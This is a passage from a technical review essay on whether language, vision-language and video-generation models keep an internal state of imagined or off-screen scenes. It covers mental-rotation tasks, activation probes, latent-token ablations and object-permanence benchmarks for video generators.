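The models' bigger advantage was that they could write. A model that writes "the straight side is now at the bottom" can reread that line at the next step, whereas the people had no notepad. GPT-5's score fell from 3.35 at its highest reasoning setting to 2.97, 2.53 and 2.04 as the researchers reduced the amount of reasoning. The scores therefore show that the models can work out what an imagined figure looks like, but not how much of the figure their activations contain at any one time.

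McCarty and Morales mainly want to know whether mental images are like pictures or like lists of statements. They think the models succeed by manipulating language, which would mean the task does not require a picture. Their evidence that language alone is enough is limited, because developers train most leading models on images as well as text. Among the open models, Qwen 3 VL, which accepts images, scored 1.99 and the text-only Qwen 3 scored 1.58, a difference that could be due to chance.

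A system can model the figure in words or in pictures. If it correctly updates a description such as "curve on top, straight side below, hook at the bottom", it is tracking the figure. A system that only associates D and J with umbrellas might solve the 1989 examples, which its training data may include, but would probably fail on most of the new ones. A minimal pair would test this more sharply. If the instructions turn the D to the right instead, the answer should no longer be "umbrella".

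When the researchers had o3 draw every step with an image generator, its score dropped from 3.13 to 2.77. This is weak evidence against mental pictures, because image generators often make mistakes when they combine shapes, and a wrong drawing can mislead the model at the next step. The human results are more relevant. One participant reported no mental imagery and got the lowest possible score on a standard imagery questionnaire, but still came fifth out of 100. Across all participants, more vivid imagery was not associated with better answers.

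### Turning a stack of cubes

Models do much worse when the object is shown in a picture and has to be rotated in three dimensions. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, Hayashi and Hirata (2026) used 40 problems that each show a stack of small cubes and three alternatives. Two alternatives are the original stack seen from another angle, and the task is to find the one that is not. GPT-5.2 scored 50%, compared with about 79% for people and 33% for guessing.

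Hayashi and Hirata then connected GPT-5.2 to a program that stored each stack as a three-dimensional object, turned it on command and sent back a picture, so the model no longer had to hold the object in its activations or imagine the turn. Its accuracy over ten runs was still 50% to 62.5%. When the program could also reset every stack to the same standard view, accuracy rose to 85% to 97.5%. GPT-5.2 could evidently compare two stacks seen from the same angle, but it could not work out how to turn them to that angle.

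A simpler test suggests why. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 an object before and after a 15-degree turn and asked which way it had turned. The model identified one of six directions correctly. After a downward turn, it answered "up" and explained that the top was visible. When asked to draw an object turned 30 degrees to the left, four image generators returned the original picture unchanged.

The letter tasks and the cube-stack task make different demands, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. A quarter turn of a letter is easy to put into words, because the left side becomes the bottom. A 15-degree turn of a cube stack has no such short description, and the model first has to extract the shape from a picture. Hayashi and Hirata conclude that GPT-5.2 lacks basic visual skills, such as detecting depth and movement. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether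 a model can keep track of a scene it has invented in words.

The transformer design does not seem to be the obstacle. VGGT, a transformer trained specifically to recover camera positions, found the rotation between two views in 41 of 80 cases. The language model with the rotation program aligned the views in 14 of 80, although it had up to 12 attempts at each. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and models trained on more data of this kind may do better. However, the newer GPT-5.4 scored only 45% to 52% with the program.

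### Asking how vivid the image is

Researchers could also ask models about their imagery, as psychologists ask people. *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans* (Ranjan and Odegaard, 2025) compares vividness ratings from 2,743 people with those of six open language models from Google and Meta. One questionnaire lists four images for each of eight scenes. For example, the scene of a rising sun includes an image of a rainbow appearing.

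The models' ratings matched the character they were prompted to play. On a scale from 32 to 160, their average total was 43 when the prompt described someone who cannot form mental images and 141 when it described someone with extremely vivid imagery. With no such description, it was 115. The totals are therefore not evidence of what a model's activations contain.

Ranjan and Odegaard looked instead at which ratings rise and fall together. They drew a network in which each point is an image, and two images are linked if their ratings were related after controlling for the ratings of all the others. The sum of an image's links measures how central it is. The median correlation of these sums was 0.66 between human groups and 0.13 between models and people. In the human networks, images from the same scene tended to cluster together, while most of the model networks formed a single cluster.

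The 0.66 figure is somewhat inflated because some of the human groups share participants. Correlations between Florida and the separate Polish groups ranged from 0.47 to 0.60, still far above 0.13. Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that people's ratings reflect how experience has organised their memories, which text alone does not reproduce.

The method offers a simpler explanation. The researchers made the simulated people differ by changing the prompt, whereas real people differ in their memory and imagery. An instruction such as "you cannot form mental images" lowers all 32 ratings at once, which would tend to produce a single cluster whatever the model does with each scene. The patients with hippocampal damage also showed that vividness is a poor guide to coherence, even in people.

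### Telling a text-only model to "see"

Questionnaires and puzzles show only a model's answers, so other researchers have examined the activations. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Qwen3, a family of language models trained only on text, and told the models to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. They then compared the models' activations with those of DINOv2, a vision encoder trained only on images, when it was given the matching pictures.

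The two networks use different lists of numbers, so comparing the numbers directly would be meaningless. Wang and colleagues compared neighbours instead. For each of 1,024 captions, they found the k captions with the most similar activations in the language model. For the matching picture, they found the k pictures with the most similar activations in the vision encoder. The alignment is the average overlap,

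Align = (1/n) Σ_i |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k,

where n is the number of pairs and N(i) and N′(i) are the two sets of neighbours for pair i. If k is 10 and three of the ten neighbours match, that pair contributes 0.3. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance.

For a caption describing nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice wrapped in an omelette, Qwen3 generated text about where people eat the dish when given no cue. The caption's neighbours then included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a Korean–Chinese cultural centre. When instructed to "see", the model generated text about rice, egg and shrimp, and the neighbours included filled pancakes and spaghetti. The vision encoder also places pictures of food near each other, so its neighbours overlapped more with Qwen3's. On average, "see" raised alignment with the vision encoder and lowered it with an audio encoder, while "hear" did the opposite.

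This could happen if the instruction made the model call up something like a picture. It could also happen because the model writes about appearance when told to, and its activations reflect what it has written. Several of the results favour the second explanation:

- Adding the cue without letting the model write anything lowered the alignment.
- Alignment rose as the model wrote up to 256 tokens, then fell at 512 as the text tended to wander off the subject.
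- Rewriting the text to remove words about the senses reduced the alignment.
- Rewriting a "see" text as a description of sounds moved the activations towards the audio encoder.
- "Describe", which mentions neither sight nor imagination, could produce higher alignment than "imagine".

When Wang and colleagues added ten random visual descriptions to each caption, alignment fell, so visual words help only if they suit the scene. They also found the effect throughout the network, which rules out a superficial change in the last layer. But every layer receives the words already written, so this does not show that a picture came before the words. Applying the same neighbour test to simple word counts from the generated text would provide a useful input baseline.

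The cue can also mislead the model. Given a caption for a map of Suess, a place on Mars, the model told to "see" generated speculation about Narnia and Dr. Seuss, and the overlap fell. In a practical test, Qwen3-14B answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, and its score rose from 64.8% to 67.1% when it was asked to imagine seeing the scene.

Even a perfect score on this measure would not be evidence that a model represents the layout of an imagined scene. The model has to group fried rice with spaghetti instead of with a lizard, which takes general knowledge about how things look. It could have that knowledge without representing which side of the plate the shrimp is on.

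### Reading "above" from the activations

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model represents spatial layout. They gave Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, sentences of the form "The cup is above the table", made from 61 objects and six relations. A linear probe identified the relation from the activations at the last word with near-perfect accuracy, even for objects left out of the probe's training.

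The input baseline would do just as well, because a probe that received only a list of the words in each sentence could identify the relation every time from the word "above". The model has carried information from "above" to "table", but any network that reads whole sentences has to do something similar. This result does not count as a learned model of space under the conditions against trivial world models.

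A harder task would require the model to combine words. "The cup is below the table" and "The table is below the cup" contain the same words, so a probe on word counts cannot identify which object is higher. A second sentence could place a lamp relative to the table, and researchers could probe the model for the lamp's position relative to the cup, which neither sentence states. If the wording varied enough, success would show that the model had inferred part of the layout.

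Tehenan and colleagues also looked at how the six relations are arranged in the activations. In a spatial map, "above" and "below" should point in opposite directions, and "diagonally above and right" should be close to the sum of "above" and "right". They found both patterns after reducing the activations to a few dimensions. In a late layer, the directions for "in front of" and "behind" were then within 6 degrees of exact opposites, and the sums for flat diagonals were off by 6 degrees on average.

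In the full activations, however, those figures were 84 and 67 degrees, so the directions for "in front of" and "behind" were almost at right angles, as unrelated directions would be. The reduction may have produced part of the neat pattern, because it subtracts the average of the relations' directions and then keeps the dimensions along which the relations differ most. Subtracting the average of any two different directions from each one makes them exact opposites. With six directions the effect is weaker, but it still makes the arrangement look tidier than it is.

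The researchers then tested whether the model uses these directions. They added one of them to the activations just before the answer and asked where the object was. The model gave the intended answer in 74.3% of 600 trials. This worked every time for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind".

The researchers judged the edits only by whether the model named the direction, so the edits may only have made particular words more likely. They did not test whether related answers changed too, such as whether the table was now above the cup.

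### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

In the experiments with "see" and "above", the words in the text already contain much of what researchers find in the activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) largely avoided this problem by asking models in Anthropic's Claude family to write out a given sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Other prompts told the model not to think about aquariums.

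To find a direction for "aquariums", Lindsey recorded the activations when a model was about to discuss aquariums and subtracted its average activations for other words. The measure was the cosine similarity between this direction c and the activations h during the sentence,

cos(h, c) = h·c / (|h| |c|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. As a baseline, Lindsey measured the similarity to directions for other unrelated words.

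The concept was more strongly present when models were instructed to think about it than when they were instructed not to. In most models, it was above the baseline even with the instruction not to think about it. Both prompts contain the word "aquariums", so the word alone cannot explain the difference. Promising a reward for thinking about the word had a similar effect to a direct instruction. Prompts that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative phrase produced a much smaller difference or none.

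In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation of the word faded to baseline by the last layer, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote. In some older models it lasted through the final layer, more like a tendency to say the word. A request to think of something can therefore produce an internal state that does not appear in the text, which the other experiments on imagination do not show.

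The measurement detects a topic. The same direction might be active whether the aquarium is round or square, and whether it holds one fish or twenty. Lindsey also notes that the model probably uses much the same mechanism when it prepares to talk about a subject. To find an imagined scene, researchers would have to ask the model to imagine a particular aquarium, such as one with a red fish on the left and a blue one on the right, and read the positions of the fish from its activations while it writes about something else.

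Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether models can distinguish such thoughts from their input. While a model read a sentence, Lindsey added the direction for an unrelated word, such as "bread", to its activations. The model could often name the added word when asked what word it was thinking about, and could still copy the sentence exactly when asked to repeat it. All the models did better than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. So these models can sometimes distinguish text they received from a concept that was active at the same time. Models that describe missing images fail to make a similar distinction, though in Lindsey's test the prompt specified which of the two to report.

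### Hidden tokens that are supposed to be imagination

Some engineers have tried to give vision-language models a way to imagine without producing words. In latent visual reasoning, the model stops choosing words for a few steps, typically 6 to 12, and instead receives its own last activations as input. These activations are lists of numbers called latent tokens. They do not appear in the text, and developers describe them as intermediate visual steps or as imagination.

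During training, the engineers supply a helper image for each question, usually an enlarged part of the original picture. A vision encoder turns it into target tokens z*, and the model learns to produce latent tokens ẑ that resemble them. The quantity that training reduces is

L = −(1/T) Σ_t log P(y_t) + γ (1/K) Σ_k ℓ(ẑ_k, z*_k).

The first part is small when the model gives a high probability to each of the T correct words y_t. The second is small when the model's K latent tokens are close to their targets. γ sets the balance between the two. The second part does not require the model to use the latent tokens when it answers.

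Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested whether four such models use their latent tokens. They replaced these tokens with zeros, random noise or tokens from part of an unrelated picture, or skipped them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on VisCoT, a set of questions about details in pictures. For LanteRn and Monet, the results are for the versions that had completed all stages of training.

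| Latent tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 83 | 83 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 82 | 85 |
| Random noise | 61 | 74 | 82 | 82 |
| From an unrelated picture | 64 | 73 | 82 | 81 |
| Skipped | 60 | 78 | 82 | 83 |
| From the correct helper image | 63 | 77 | 83 | 86 |

Accuracy hardly changed. In an earlier version of Monet, zeros reduced accuracy from 76% to 41%, but skipping the tokens left it at 78%, so the zeros probably disrupted the model instead of removing something it needed. Tokens from the correct helper image did not help much either, so the models both imagine badly and make little use of a good substitute.

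Viveiros and colleagues traced this to the training data. An enlarged part of a picture adds little to what the model can get from the whole picture. When they trained two versions of LanteRn, one with the correct helper images and one with meaningless placeholders, both scored 79%. They then covered the relevant part of each picture, so that only the helper image showed it. A model trained this way scored 75% with the correct helper images and about 60% with uninformative ones, so it had learned to rely on the helper images.

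Their most revealing test used rotation instead of enlargement. The model saw a shape like a Tetris piece before and after a rotation, and had to choose the result of applying the same rotation to another piece. It had learned to use a picture of the intermediate step but not to produce one. It chose correctly 86% of the time with tokens from the helper image, which showed the rotation, but 33% of the time with its own latent tokens, compared with 25% for guessing.

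The problem was in the latent tokens, which in most of the models varied much less from one question to the next than the targets did. In LanteRn their average cosine similarity was 0.98, so they contained almost nothing specific to the question. When the researchers compared each model's tokens with about 300 helper images, the best match was the right image at most 3.3% of the time.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, reached the same conclusion about Monet and another model, Mirage, which also receives the picture it reasons about. Replacing all of Monet's latent tokens with the same list of numbers changed its accuracy by at most one percentage point on three tests. Replacing Mirage's tokens with noise also made little difference. In one version, values close to zero caused a large drop in accuracy, but the model had started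 repeating itself.

They also wrote 30 new questions about the parts of pictures that Monet's latent tokens were supposed to represent. Given the tokens without the picture, the model did worse than models that guessed from the text of the question. With the picture, it answered 77% correctly.

Imagining in words had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues replaced the helper images in Monet's training data with written descriptions of them, and trained a model, CapImagine, to write such descriptions before answering. It scored 85.9% on V*, a test of small details in large pictures, compared with 83.3% for Monet. When another model rewrote the descriptions to lead to a wrong answer, CapImagine's score fell to 22.5%.

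That fall is not directly comparable with the results for latent tokens, because a description that supports the wrong answer is a much stronger intervention than a row of zeros. A fairer comparison is with a model trained on the same questions with a single placeholder in place of each description. That model scored 82.7%, so the descriptions added about three points. The larger drop shows that CapImagine follows its own text even when the picture contradicts it, much as other models did when researchers swapped the picture halfway through their reasoning.

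These studies show that particular models do not use the tokens their designers set aside for imagination. Neither study changed the ordinary activations from which a model computes its words, so they do not rule out that language models have an internal state of an imagined scene.

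## Whether a generated world goes on off camera

Unlike a description of an imagined garden, a generated video can be wrong about what happens off camera, because its opening frames and prompt often determine what should happen there. In an example from *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, a cat sits on a bedroom floor and, in the prompt, it jumps onto the bed. When the camera turns away and later turns back, the cat should be on the bed.

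Turning the camera changes what a viewer can observe but not what happens in the room. Duan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LiveWorld*, express this as two separate steps,

W_t = E(W_<t), F_t = R(W_t, C_t),

where E advances the state of the world, W, from its earlier states, and R draws the frame F from the current state and the camera's position C. The camera appears only in the second step, so the cat should end up in the same place whether or not the camera turns. Most video generators have no separate W. They compute new frames from earlier frames and the instructions,

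F_t = V(F_<t, C_t).

If no earlier frame shows the jump, it can affect later frames only through the prompt or through something the network has computed internally.

### Processes that stop behind a curtain

In March 2026 Ma and colleagues released STEVO-Bench, a set of 225 tasks that each start an everyday process, such as a match burning or water filling a glass, and then interrupt the view. They prompted ordinary generators in text to put a curtain or cardboard in front of the camera, or to turn off the light. They instructed generators with camera controls to look away and back. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, discarded videos in which the process never started or the object never disappeared. It then judged whether the process in each remaining video continued, obeyed physics and left everything else unchanged.

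Google's Veo 3 did best, but met all three requirements in only 8.7% of its videos. The four camera-controlled generators never met all three, and the process advanced in at most 3.4% of their videos. One of them, HY-WorldPlay, kept the scene coherent in 88.2% of its videos but advanced the process in none, much the same result as showing the last visible moment again would give.

Low scores could also mean that the generators cannot depict these processes at all, so the researchers ran tasks without the interruption. The process advanced in an average of 84.6% of the uninterrupted videos and 17.4% of the interrupted ones across Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. An air mattress that deflated normally in full view stopped deflating when the light went out. The generators evidently contain general knowledge of how a mattress deflates. The interrupted task also requires some record of how far this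 particular mattress has deflated.

When camera-controlled generators did produce movement, they tended not to follow the camera instructions. During a rocket launch, one tilted the camera up to follow the rocket instead of turning right. Ma and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause, because developers teach camera control partly with rendered tours of motionless scenes. If they are right, the test is harder to interpret for a generator than for a real room, because an instruction to turn the camera both hides the event and makes the request resemble training clips in which nothing happens.

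### Six measurements for one cat

The cat test can go wrong in several ways. The camera may never turn, or the cat may stay in the frame as if attached to it. After the turn, the cat may still be on the floor, or there may be two cats or none. WRBench, the benchmark that *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* introduced in June 2026, separates these failures with six measurements:

1. whether the camera followed the requested path, for generators that accept one;
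2. whether it moved in the intended direction, for generators that accept only text;
3. whether the images stayed intact;
4. whether the object's position and state were right while it was visible;
5. whether the object left the view and came back clearly enough to judge;
6. whether its position and state were right when it came back.

The researchers tested 23 generators on 9,600 videos, but only 2,073 of the videos contained a return that could be judged. Some of the generators with the best visible scores could rarely be given the final measurement because they kept their subject in the frame. Hailuo 2.3, for example, produced a usable return in 6.3% of its videos, compared with 73% for Gen3C, which stores a three-dimensional record of footage it has received.

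The researchers conclude that objects returning to view usually resume in the state they were in when they left. More frequent returns did not improve this result. Objects came back in 13% of videos when the camera turned one way and 40% when it turned the other, but the average score for their state differed by less than 0.01.

A larger network did not help either. When Wan-Fun 2.1 grew from 1.3 to 14 billion parameters, usable returns rose from 13.8% to 18.2%, but the score for the returning object's state fell from 0.657 to 0.621. The score is the average probability that a vision-language model assigns to the correct answers to yes-or-no questions about the video. Each average comes from fewer than a hundred of the roughly 400 to 500 videos per generator, and the clips differ between the two versions. The fall is too small to show that the larger network does worse, but there is no sign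 of the improvement one might expect from a tenfold increase in size.

Objects that changed in place, for example by folding or tipping over, were the hardest. These changes lowered the score for the returning state by 0.068 on average, while moving the object to a new place raised it by 0.038. Gen3C scored 0.711 when the object had moved and 0.559 when it had changed in place. It keeps a record of where surfaces were, which cannot include a change that no frame showed.

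These scores do not isolate the effect of turning the camera away. Of the 16 generators that accept more than text, 13 had a higher state score after the camera returned than while the object was visible. The larger Wan-Fun 2.1, for example, scored 0.621 after the return and 0.530 with the object in view. The two scores come from different sets of clips, but the generators must often get the event wrong even when it is on camera. STEVO-Bench's comparison with uninterrupted videos is therefore stronger evidence that generators fail because an event goes out of view.

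### Checking where an object went

Both benchmarks use a vision-language model as judge. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *World Observer*, argue that such a judge cannot reliably tell from the frames how far an object travelled, because the camera and the object often move at the same time. In their two examples, the judge mistakenly accepted motion as consistent when an object had stopped while out of view and when a car came back on a path that did not continue its earlier one.

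Their alternative locates the object in three dimensions, using one network to find it in the frame and another to estimate its distance. They compare its displacement d, from the last frame before it leaves to the first frame after it returns, with a reference displacement r:

score = max(0, d·r / max(|d|, |r|)²).

If a car should have driven 10 metres, a generated car scores 1 for driving 10 metres in the right direction, 0.5 for driving 5 or 20 metres in that direction, and 0 for staying still or reversing. The expected motion can come from real footage or from the car's own motion before it left the frame. *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (2026) also compares generated objects with real footage, using 360° video. Because this video records every direction at once, researchers can extract both the view a model receives and the view it should later produce.

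Choi and colleagues' two examples are too few to show how often judges make such mistakes. In STEVO-Bench, the judge agreed with human raters about whether a process had advanced in 79.5% of cases, and the raters agreed with each other in 74.7%. But people watch the same flat frames, so their agreement does not establish where an object really went. Measuring displacement misses changes that happen in place, such as melting ice, which WRBench found hardest. Real footage also shows only one possible continuation, and a cat that went left in the recording might reasonably have gone right.

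### Systems that keep a state outside the view

Engineers have tried to give generators a memory of what has left the frame. VMem retrieves earlier views, and in Ma and colleagues' tests it reproduced the opening frame accurately after the camera turned back, but the process in the scene had not advanced. HyDRA has a memory designed for objects that leave and return, yet it had the lowest score in WRBench for the returning object's state, at 0.445. Stored frames show only how the object last looked, so the generator still has to work out what has happened since.

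LiveWorld simulates what happens off camera. It stores the motionless background as a three-dimensional cloud of points and places a "monitor", a stationary virtual camera, in front of anything that moves. If the user looks away from a dog eating its food, a generator continues the video from the monitor's position, guided by a text description of what the dog is expected to do. When the user looks back, the system projects the updated dog into the scene. Duan and colleagues report large improvements on their own benchmark. In WRBench, LiveWorld brought objects back in 39.6% of videos, but its state score of 0.600 was lower than the scores of all four versions of Wan-Fun, which store nothing outside the view. LiveWorld sometimes returned a duplicate of the object.

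World Observer generates a low-resolution panoramic video, covering every direction, alongside the video the user watches. The two videos exchange information through attention, so the main video can draw a returning car using its current position in the panorama. On simulated street scenes, the displacement score was 0.531 with the panorama and 0.387 without it. Without the panorama, more objects left and returned as they should (67%, compared with 58%), but their movements while out of view were less accurate.

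Both systems keep drawing the hidden object in a part of the generated video outside the user's frame. As with DeepMind's simulated rooms, engineers built in a place for the state of the scene, so these systems cannot be used to tell whether an ordinary generator learns one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the training data instead. In *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, they created 1.5 million synthetic examples about objects that persist and cannot pass through each other, and used them to train an existing generator further.

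### A box near the edge of a table

The cat test's prompt states that the cat jumps onto the bed, so even with better cameras and judges, a generator could put the cat there by following the words, without tracking the jump. *WorldExam* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by leaving consequences out of the prompt. For example, a prompt may have a character walk forward without mentioning the stairs ahead. Of the 20 models tested, those controlled by movement commands often generated surroundings that did not respond.

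*The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, November 2026) goes further by making the outcome depend on a detail of the first frame. In one minimal pair, a 20-centimetre cube rests near the edge of a desk. Its centre of mass is 2.9 centimetres inside the edge in one picture, so it stays, and 2.9 centimetres past the edge in the other, so it falls. The prompt is the same for both pictures and mentions both outcomes. Nothing is hidden, so FlipTest measures an earlier step rather than memory. A generator that does not extract the cube's position from the first frame has no correct state to carry through a camera turn.

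The researchers tested 11 generators on 300 pairs, half of them simulated and half realistic, though most of the realistic pictures were edited or synthetic. Two vision-language models judged which outcome each video showed. A pair counted as solved only if both judges found the correct outcome in both videos. The best generator, Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, solved 18.3% of the pairs, less than the 25% that guessing would solve. It solved 31.3% of the realistic pairs and 5.3% of the simulated ones.

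### How a score can fall below chance

The 25% figure comes from tossing a separate coin for each picture, which gets both right with probability ½ × ½. A generator might instead ignore the cube's position and make it fall with probability p in either picture. It would then solve the pair only if the cube fell in the video where it should and stayed put in the other, which has probability p(1 − p). That is 25% when p is 0.5, 9% when p is 0.9, and zero when the cube always falls. A generator that strongly favors one outcome therefore does worse than guessing. Unclear videos and disagreements between the judges also count as failures, which lowers the score further.

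The results for Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 fit this explanation:

| Result for the pair | Simulated pairs | Realistic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes right | 8 | 47 |
| Same outcome in both videos | 100 | 86 |
| Outcomes swapped | 4 | 4 |
| At least one unclear video | 11 | 2 |
| Judges disagreed | 27 | 11 |

A generator that varied its outcomes at random would swap pairs about as often as it solved them. Together, the 11 generators solved 60 simulated pairs and swapped 42, which is not far from even. They solved 307 realistic pairs and swapped 55. When they treated two realistic pictures differently, they were usually right, so an overall score below chance does not mean that the picture had no influence. Luo and colleagues suggest that realistic pictures offer familiar cues, such as a cup hanging over an edge. Generators might associate such a cue with falling without representing the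 position of the cup's weight, much as Kang and colleagues' generators relied on colour to determine a ball's shape.

Two further tests used only simulated scenes. The control test checked whether a generator responds to the boundary or to any small change in the picture. It used four equally spaced positions, at −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ from the boundary. Only the middle step crosses the boundary, so only that step should change the outcome. For each generator, the researchers subtracted the rate at which outcomes changed on the outer steps from the rate on the middle step. The differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.07, and none was distinguishable from zero.

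In the sweeps, the researchers moved the object through 30 positions per scene and tested three of the video generators. The share of videos in which the event happened differed by at most 0.06 between the two sides of the boundary. It stayed flat even at the ends of the sweep, where the correct outcome is easiest to see, so difficulty distinguishing millimetre differences cannot be the whole explanation.

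### What other systems extracted from the same frames

The vision-language model Gemini 3.6 Flash changed its answer on 61% of the steps that crossed the boundary and on 15% of those that did not. Another vision-language model, Gemini 4 Argon, answered in words and solved 87.3% of the realistic pairs. It made most of its mistakes near the boundary, where its accuracy in the sweeps fell to 38%.

Luo and colleagues then let Gemini 4 Argon write and run code to measure the picture before answering. The agent solved 93.3% of the realistic pairs and made only three mistakes on the 480 sweep frames. Another version also rebuilt the scene in a physics simulator, but running the simulation changed its answer in only 4 of 761 cases, because the physics was easy once the agent had measured the relevant distances.

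The first frames therefore contain the information that determines the outcome. We can't tell from the comparison how much of that information reaches a video generator's activations. The measuring agent typically spent about ten minutes on each picture, while a generator has no separate measurement step.

The researchers put the correct outcome in the prompt to find out whether drawing was the obstacle. For example, they wrote that the box falls, instead of mentioning that it might stay or fall. The share of pairs that Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 solved rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, and every other generator improved too. Only one judge scored these videos, but that explains little of the rise, because using that judge alone in the original test would have raised the result for realistic pairs from 31.3% to just 34.7%.

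The best generator can therefore usually draw the right event when the prompt specifies it. Its main difficulty is predicting the outcome from the picture. Drawing still causes some failures, since the generator missed 39.3% of the simulated pairs even when the prompt contained the answer.

### Failing to draw a state and failing to hold one

All these benchmarks score finished videos, so they don't show why a model failed. If the cat is still on the floor when the camera returns, the network may never have represented the jump, may have stored the cat's position without updating it, or may have computed the new position without that affecting the picture. The improvement in FlipTest does not rule out the last possibility, because words in the prompt could influence the drawing even if an internal estimate of the cube's position does not.

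The failures are good evidence that these generators do not reliably use an up-to-date state of the scene to produce their pictures. If a network recorded the cat's position but did not use it, that record would not count as a world model. It would still matter for explaining the failure, since engineers would then need to connect the record to the output instead of teaching the network to track the cat.

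In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) found a gap of this kind in V-JEPA 2, a successor to LeCun's V-JEPA. Its encoder represents the video, and its predictor fills in regions that the researchers hide. After a box closed over a ball, a probe could still read the box's contents from the encoder's activations 3.5 seconds later. When the researchers applied that probe to the predictor's output for the same region, it found the ball in only 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that.

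They then trained only the predictor for 3,000 more steps on synthetic scenes with containers. The share of test scenes in which its prediction matched a box with the ball inside rose from 5% to 100%, and it still predicted an empty box when the box had never held a ball. The encoder had already been supplying enough information, but the predictor had not been using it.

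## What video generators encode but do not show

V-JEPA 2's encoder supplied information about a hidden ball, but its predictor failed to use it. A video generator might similarly represent an object's motion correctly and still draw it wrongly.

### Reading gravity from the activations

Kneifl and colleagues looked for such representations by giving generators videos whose physics they knew exactly. They simulated 200 videos each of a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding, and a ball flying through the air under gravity that varied from video to video. They tested three open generators, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. They added noise to each video, ran the generator for a single denoising pass, and recorded its activations. The generator also received the clean first frame, but no text description.

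They then fitted linear probes to read quantities such as speed and gravity, and tested them on videos left out of the fitting. The score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where y is the true value for each video, ŷ is the probe's reading and ȳ is the average of the true values. Suppose three balls have speeds of 2, 4 and 6. Always guessing the average, 4, gives squared errors that add up to 8. A probe that reads 3, 4 and 5 has squared errors adding up to 2, so its R² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and a probe that does worse than that has a negative score. When the researchers shuffled the true values among the videos and fitted the probes again, the average R² was −0.056, so the method does not produce high scores by itself.

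The input baseline was the same kind of probe on the generator's inputs, the noised video and the first frame. The table shows results when the video and the noise are equally strong, with the baseline's R² in brackets.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling speed | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
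| Launch angle | 0.95 (0.26) | 0.92 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.18) |
| Angle between two balls' paths before they collide | 0.54 (−0.05) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.03 (0.05) |

A probe can read most of the rolling speed from the input, so the generators added little, although rolling speed would look like the strongest result without the baseline. Gravity and launch angle are better evidence because, even with the least noise, probes on the activations scored 0.40 to 0.69 higher than the baseline for both in every generator.

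Gravity is hard to read from the input because no single frame shows it. If a ball's heights at three evenly spaced moments are h₁, h₂ and h₃, gravity is 2h₂ − h₁ − h₃ in matching units. For heights of 10, 12 and 12, that gives 2. A linear probe could calculate this from the heights, but the input contains only a compressed picture, so something has to locate the ball first. The result of such a calculation is easy to read from the generators' activations.

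A network computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain more information about a particular clip than the input does, as Saeed Ghorbani explains in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*. The network can, however, put that information into a form that a simple probe, or its own later layers, can use. Kneifl and colleagues' conclusion that the generators add information their input does not carry is therefore too strong.

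### At the ball, and in new scenes

The probes in the table read only the tokens in a small disc around the ball, about 1–2% of the total. When Kneifl and colleagues instead averaged the activations over the whole picture, the R² for gravity fell to between 0.13 and 0.23. The information about gravity is therefore concentrated around the ball, although the network has to combine several frames to compute it.

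This method may leak information, because the disc's position in each frame came from the simulator and the choice of tokens could itself reveal the ball's path. To check, the researchers moved a disc of the same size along a mirror image of that path. Probes on this disc could still partly recover quantities related to direction, so some information probably does leak, but they did clearly worse than probes at the ball. The evidence for launch angle is safer than the evidence for gravity, because a probe on the whole picture, which needs no disc, still scored 0.61 to 0.71 for launch angle, compared with 0.08 to 0.21 for its baseline.

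Next, the researchers tested the probes on changed scenes: a different floor, a soda can instead of a ball, a view from the side, and five colliding balls instead of two. Without adjustment, the median R² was only 0.16. The readings usually still rose and fell with the true values but were on the wrong scale. After the researchers corrected the scale using ten videos from each new scene, the median was 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, but only 0.30 for Open-Sora. A probe that had only learned the look of the original scenes would not have worked this well in the first two models. In Open-Sora, a high score on familiar scenes is weak evidence that a probe will work on unfamiliar ones.

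### Making the ball roll the other way

To test whether the generators use this information, Kneifl and colleagues took 52 starting noise patterns from which each model generated a ball rolling left. They repeated the generation while pushing the activations in one layer towards the probe's direction for "right" during the first quarter of generation. The ball then rolled right in 45% of cases for Wan, 35% for CogVideoX and 31% for Open-Sora. Asking in the prompt for a ball that rolls right worked in 30%, 2% and 4% of cases, respectively.

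Pushing towards "left" never made a ball roll right, so the effect depends on the direction of the push. But the ball still clearly rolled left in only 77%, 50% and 33% of those videos, which means the push often disrupted the motion or the picture.

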